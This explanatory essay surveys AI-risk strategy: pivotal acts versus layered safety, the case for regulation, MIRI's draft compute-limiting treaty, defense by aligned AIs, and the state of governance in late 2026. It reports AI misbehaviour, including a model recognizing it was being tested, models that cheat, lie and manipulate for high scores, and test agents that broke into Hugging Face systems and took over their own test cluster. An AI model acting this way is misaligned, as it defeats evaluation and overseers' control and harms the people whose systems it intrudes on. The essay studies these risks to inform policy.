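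### Many layers instead of one act

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people should be looking for one decisive change. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he calls the search a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Here the messy problem is how to reduce the risk from AI. Asking which single act would end that risk is tidier and lends itself to crisp stories about nanomachines, but Kulveit thinks it is the harder question.

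He compares AI with a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points, adding layers of protection and keeping one failure from causing the next. He grants that heroic acts can help, and that a SWAT team storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. But most of a plant's safety comes from ordinary measures, and he expects the same of AI. He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past 3 billion years.

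Bensinger found the challenge weak. He argued that AGI is new, so its effects depend on how it works and how engineers build it, and the rarity of heroes in history is weak evidence about them. Someone who relies on a general rule about complex systems gets no warning when a situation is an exception. He also thinks pivotal acts seem harder than gradual improvement partly because their advocates have described them concretely enough for people to see the difficulties. He expects humanity to die unless it uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

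Kulveit answered that he had never claimed heroism makes no difference. He agreed that the present course leads to catastrophe, but thought the world could turn away from it smoothly, without any event that people would recognize as decisive at the time. He would look for forces that pull in a good direction, such as profit, culture or technical usefulness, and for people or institutions able to strengthen them. He thought it more likely than not that developers will want parts of alignment as systems become more powerful, because aligned systems perform better, but he didn't claim this would be enough.

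Events in 2026 give some idea of how strong the commercial pressure is. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Astra's testers then told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because it often recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. A company that waits can lose customers and researchers to its rivals every week, and since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Customers reward an AI that behaves well in daily use, but that is far from evidence that it would behave well if it could take over.

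Several imperfect safeguards can be very reliable together if they fail independently. If each of four such safeguards stops 90% of dangerous projects, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. That is the 99.99% reliability needed for a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000 groups. But if 5% of the groups work in a country that applies none of the safeguards, at most 95% of the groups can be stopped, however many safeguards there are.

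The power plant is also an easier case, because its operators control the whole site and the world survives when they fail. Reactor cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and engineers learned from each accident. Bensinger's argument depends on humanity having no such chance to learn from an unaligned AGI. If early AGIs cause only limited disasters, Kulveit's approach looks much better, because people could add layers after each disaster.

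### Barten's case for regulation

Barten notes that the leading laboratories don't seem to be planning a pivotal act. If one of them aligns an AGI and uses it to cure diseases and make money, others can still build a dangerous one. He sees three ways to stay safe in the long run: an aligned AI performs a pivotal act, regulation permanently limits who can use advanced AI, or defenders with aligned AIs reliably beat attackers. He adds that there may be other ways and that these three overlap. For example, a state might use aligned AIs to enforce its regulation.

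Barten thinks that without a pivotal act, people's safety depends on regulation, and that solving alignment would hardly change the rules they need. Governments would still have to keep dangerous AI away from everyone except a few laboratories they judged safe. Governments able to do that could also deny it to those laboratories too, which would amount to a pause. If they could sustain the pause, they would have removed the danger without anyone solving alignment. Barten therefore wants people who worry about extinction to work on regulation and leave alignment to industry, which would have to prove that its AIs were safe.

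A commenter objected that even one aligned AGI could help detect and prevent dangerous ones, which would make the world a lot safer without removing the risk entirely. Barten thought this was realistic if a state used the AGI to enforce its laws, but considered passing those laws more urgent.

Barten's argument shows why regulation matters even after a technical success. It doesn't make the certainty requirement easier to meet, since regulators have to find the same unseen groups and keep watching for just as long. He calls all three options difficult. He favours regulation because he thinks governments are more likely to coordinate, especially if public concern keeps growing, than somebody is to align a superintelligence in time and then carry out a successful act.

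### What MIRI's agreement would ban

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team shows in detail what such regulation might look like. Its members would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means, and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop others. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether an AI will be that capable, so the agreement would limit the number of operations used in training.

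| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed | Up to about a week |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| New model, above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned | More than 10 weeks |

The last row is there because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of those models are openly available, so nobody can stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues think it is still possible to prevent large improvements to them.

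In the middle range, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The training could use only methods from an approved list. The limits could have exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The hardware rules would cover clusters larger than 16 H100s. Few individuals would own that many chips, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and permission. Owners couldn't destroy chips without supervision, presumably because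 they could easily hide chips by claiming to have destroyed them.

Better training methods would undermine all these limits, so the agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

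The United States and China would form the first executive council, which could add other members later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days. The vetoes would give each country a lot of power to obstruct measures against itself, so each would also keep checking the other with its own satellites and spies.

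### Who would join, and for how long?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover almost the whole world. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country with security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions.

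Together the two countries have most of the hardware, but even a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for 200 clusters of 10,000.

Countries that didn't join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them, or a rogue group, worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Gathering chips in a few places would also make them easier to disable if a member broke the rules. So this plan, too, ultimately relies on force, as Yudkowsky would expect. But unlike a laboratory carrying out a pivotal act, states would agree on the rules beforehand and use force only against those who broke them.

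The agreement has no end date, so, like Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines, it doesn't depend on a guess about how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on methods that work, and a single, internationally monitored project can proceed carefully. That could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

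### What the agreement could miss

The main threats Scher and colleagues name are countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by governments inside it. The secret projects are harder to deal with, because finding data centers with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on local police and records. A government hiding a project could make sure its own police never found it. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but may appear once governments realize how much power a superintelligence could give them.

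Scher and colleagues model much of their agreement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. People generally regard the treaty as a success because many more countries might have built nuclear weapons without it. But four failures in about half a century would be disastrous in a treaty against superintelligence, where Scher and colleagues say that even one breakout is unacceptable. Governments may have a stronger motive to comply with such a treaty, since a state that expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill its people gains nothing by building one. That motive disappears if the state's leaders come to believe they can control a superintelligence.

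A member could also break the agreement openly. The draft doesn't require chips to be destroyed, so a country that seized a cluster of 100,000 chips on its own territory could pass the training limit in about three hours, and other countries might have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories, which might give a decade or more of warning, but decided against it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

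The ban on research may matter more than the register of chips. If the ban had no effect, then even if algorithms improved by only a factor of 3 a year, the slow rate the drafters use, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to watch every chip. If the ban cut the rate of improvement to a tenth, reaching that point would take about 25 years. Sudden advances would be worse, because they would give little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about 7 on its own, and a similar step would let two or three chips do the work of 16.

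Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not be robust against an entirely different kind of AI that needed far less computation. They also doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. If world leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves. A strong enough suspicion could therefore restart the race even if it were mistaken.

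If governments adopted the agreement soon and enforced it, it could well improve humanity's odds as drastically as Arbital's definition requires. It would not meet Barten's "no-one, ever" requirement, and its drafters say it is hard to predict how well its measures would work.

### From pivotal acts to a treaty

Some people who used to favor pivotal acts now prefer an agreement of this kind. One LessWrong commenter had mostly thought about using an aligned AGI to create fast emulations of human brains, but now wants international agreements that ban dangerous technology instead, because alignment looks too difficult to rely on.

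The commenter's opponent suggested trying for consent first, and considering less consensual options only if that failed. The commenter asked how anyone would know it had failed, since by the time they were sure, it would probably be too late to do anything else. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a pivotal act in reserve, because the preparations would have to start while the treaty still seemed to be working, and might break the treaty.

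MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the institute shifted toward policy and public communication starting in mid-2023, after more than two decades focused on technical research and building up the field. Soares and Bensinger both gave feedback on the proposed agreement, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a stricter limit than the MIRI team's draft. Anyone who owned more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 would need international monitoring. If those chips are about as fast as the H100, this is half the draft's limit. At the rate of progress that the drafters assume, halving the limit gains less than eight months. It would also bring many more small owners under inspection.

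The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a proposal called Plan A in 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the deal would delay superintelligence until 2040.

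In the scenario, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter's writer finds this absurd and suggests that it is a reason to distrust the whole scenario. That goes too far, because two governments could delay superintelligence whether or not the economy grew that fast.

But the figures matter for prevention. If only 12% of people have jobs, AIs must be doing nearly all the other work, and most of those AIs would count as AGIs or come close. Plan A would then have to keep a vast number of very capable AIs under control for years, whereas the MIRI team wants to stop before AIs can automate AI research. An economy that doubles five times becomes 32 times as large. If the stock of chips grew as much, the 1% that inspectors missed would grow from 200,000 H100-equivalents to 6.4 million. A delay until 2040 lasts only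 about 14 years, so by Bensinger's test it needs a second plan that will be ready by then.

### Defense by aligned AIs

Paul Christiano rejects the idea that safety depends on one act, and expects much of it to come from aligned AIs in ordinary use. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, he argued that such AIs can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. They can also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed software flaws and made easy profits, a later unaligned AI will find it harder to gain power.

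Under this approach, certainty means that no unaligned AGI wins, even if other groups build them. The defenders don't have to find every group, which is a great advantage, but they have to be ready for all of them. If 1,000 unaligned AGIs each had an independent 1% chance of breaking through, at least one almost certainly would. In practice the attacks wouldn't be independent, because a defence that stops one attacker will probably stop others like it, so the greatest danger would come from a new kind of attack.

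Christiano (2016) wrote in *Handling destructive technology* that solving the problem of controlling AI is very valuable but only "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination, and he hasn't claimed that aligned AIs make agreements unnecessary.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that even well-controlled AGIs would protect the world. One of his worries is that careful people obey the law and hesitate to give their AGIs much freedom, while an out-of-control AGI can steal, copy itself and cause damage it doesn't have to repair. A defender might need to do things most people would find unacceptable, which leads back toward a pivotal act.

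Scher and colleagues also think defense is insufficient. They say some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, as they might in computer security, AIs may be able to attack before anyone has secured all the important systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. Having superintelligences of their own, probably with far more chips, would help defenders against a rival that is trying to outgrow them, but much less against one that only has to release a pathogen.

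### Christiano's warning of November 2026

The defense also needs reliably aligned AIs, and Christiano doesn't think developers know how to make them yet. He explained why in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to the transcript and introduction by Christiano and Wiblin, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He considers some fixes promising but none reliable.

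Christiano's main example is an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They also took over the cluster running their test. He argues that this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents hadn't come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

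He told the audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly 50%. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recalls that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. A 90% chance of lasting a century would require a yearly risk of about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of that 10%.

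Theft also came up in the interview as a difficulty for defense, one that has little to do with alignment. Christiano worries that if a careful laboratory builds a very powerful AI and holds it back for safety reasons, someone may steal it, leaving the laboratory in a close race with people who care less about safety. Mowshowitz adds in his account that protecting a model from a determined state seems impossible once it is running in commercial data centers across much of the world. Yet aligned AIs have to be widely used to take up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need, and wider use makes it easier for someone to steal one and remove its safeguards.

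BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also sees risks in not using AI while other companies and countries do. He still thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later when it matters. He recommends measures ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination, but no single decisive act.

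He can help with one small step himself, because he sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether the company releases a new model (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). But delaying a release doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model or bind OpenAI's competitors.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

As of the start of December 2026, no government is known to have accepted anything like the MIRI team's limits. EU leaders held their first summit devoted to AI on 13 November in Dublin, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was due to pass on Christiano's warning. But Freedom Bunker reports that the leaders came mostly to talk about catching up with the United States and China. The EU has promised to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites.

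In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on one narrow point, that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) called for broader talks between them about losing control of AI, and for ways to verify that nobody is developing AI secretly. It expressed hope that voluntary promises by laboratories would lead to binding rules and an international body to enforce them.

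Smaller steps are more common. Mowshowitz's late-November roundup, *AI #196*, mentions plans for "some joint guardrails", a call by US senators for action on AI, and a national policy on screening nucleic acids, which could make it harder to order the ingredients of a pathogen. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using such figures to measure the pace of progress. These are the sort of layers Kulveit has in mind. They might make some disasters less likely, but none of them would reveal a hidden cluster of chips.

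Public opinion may allow more, since Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Scher and colleagues have also planned a version of their agreement that governments could adopt in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures, because arms control has usually developed that way. But arms control has also usually been slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. There may not be that long to negotiate over AI, since Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.
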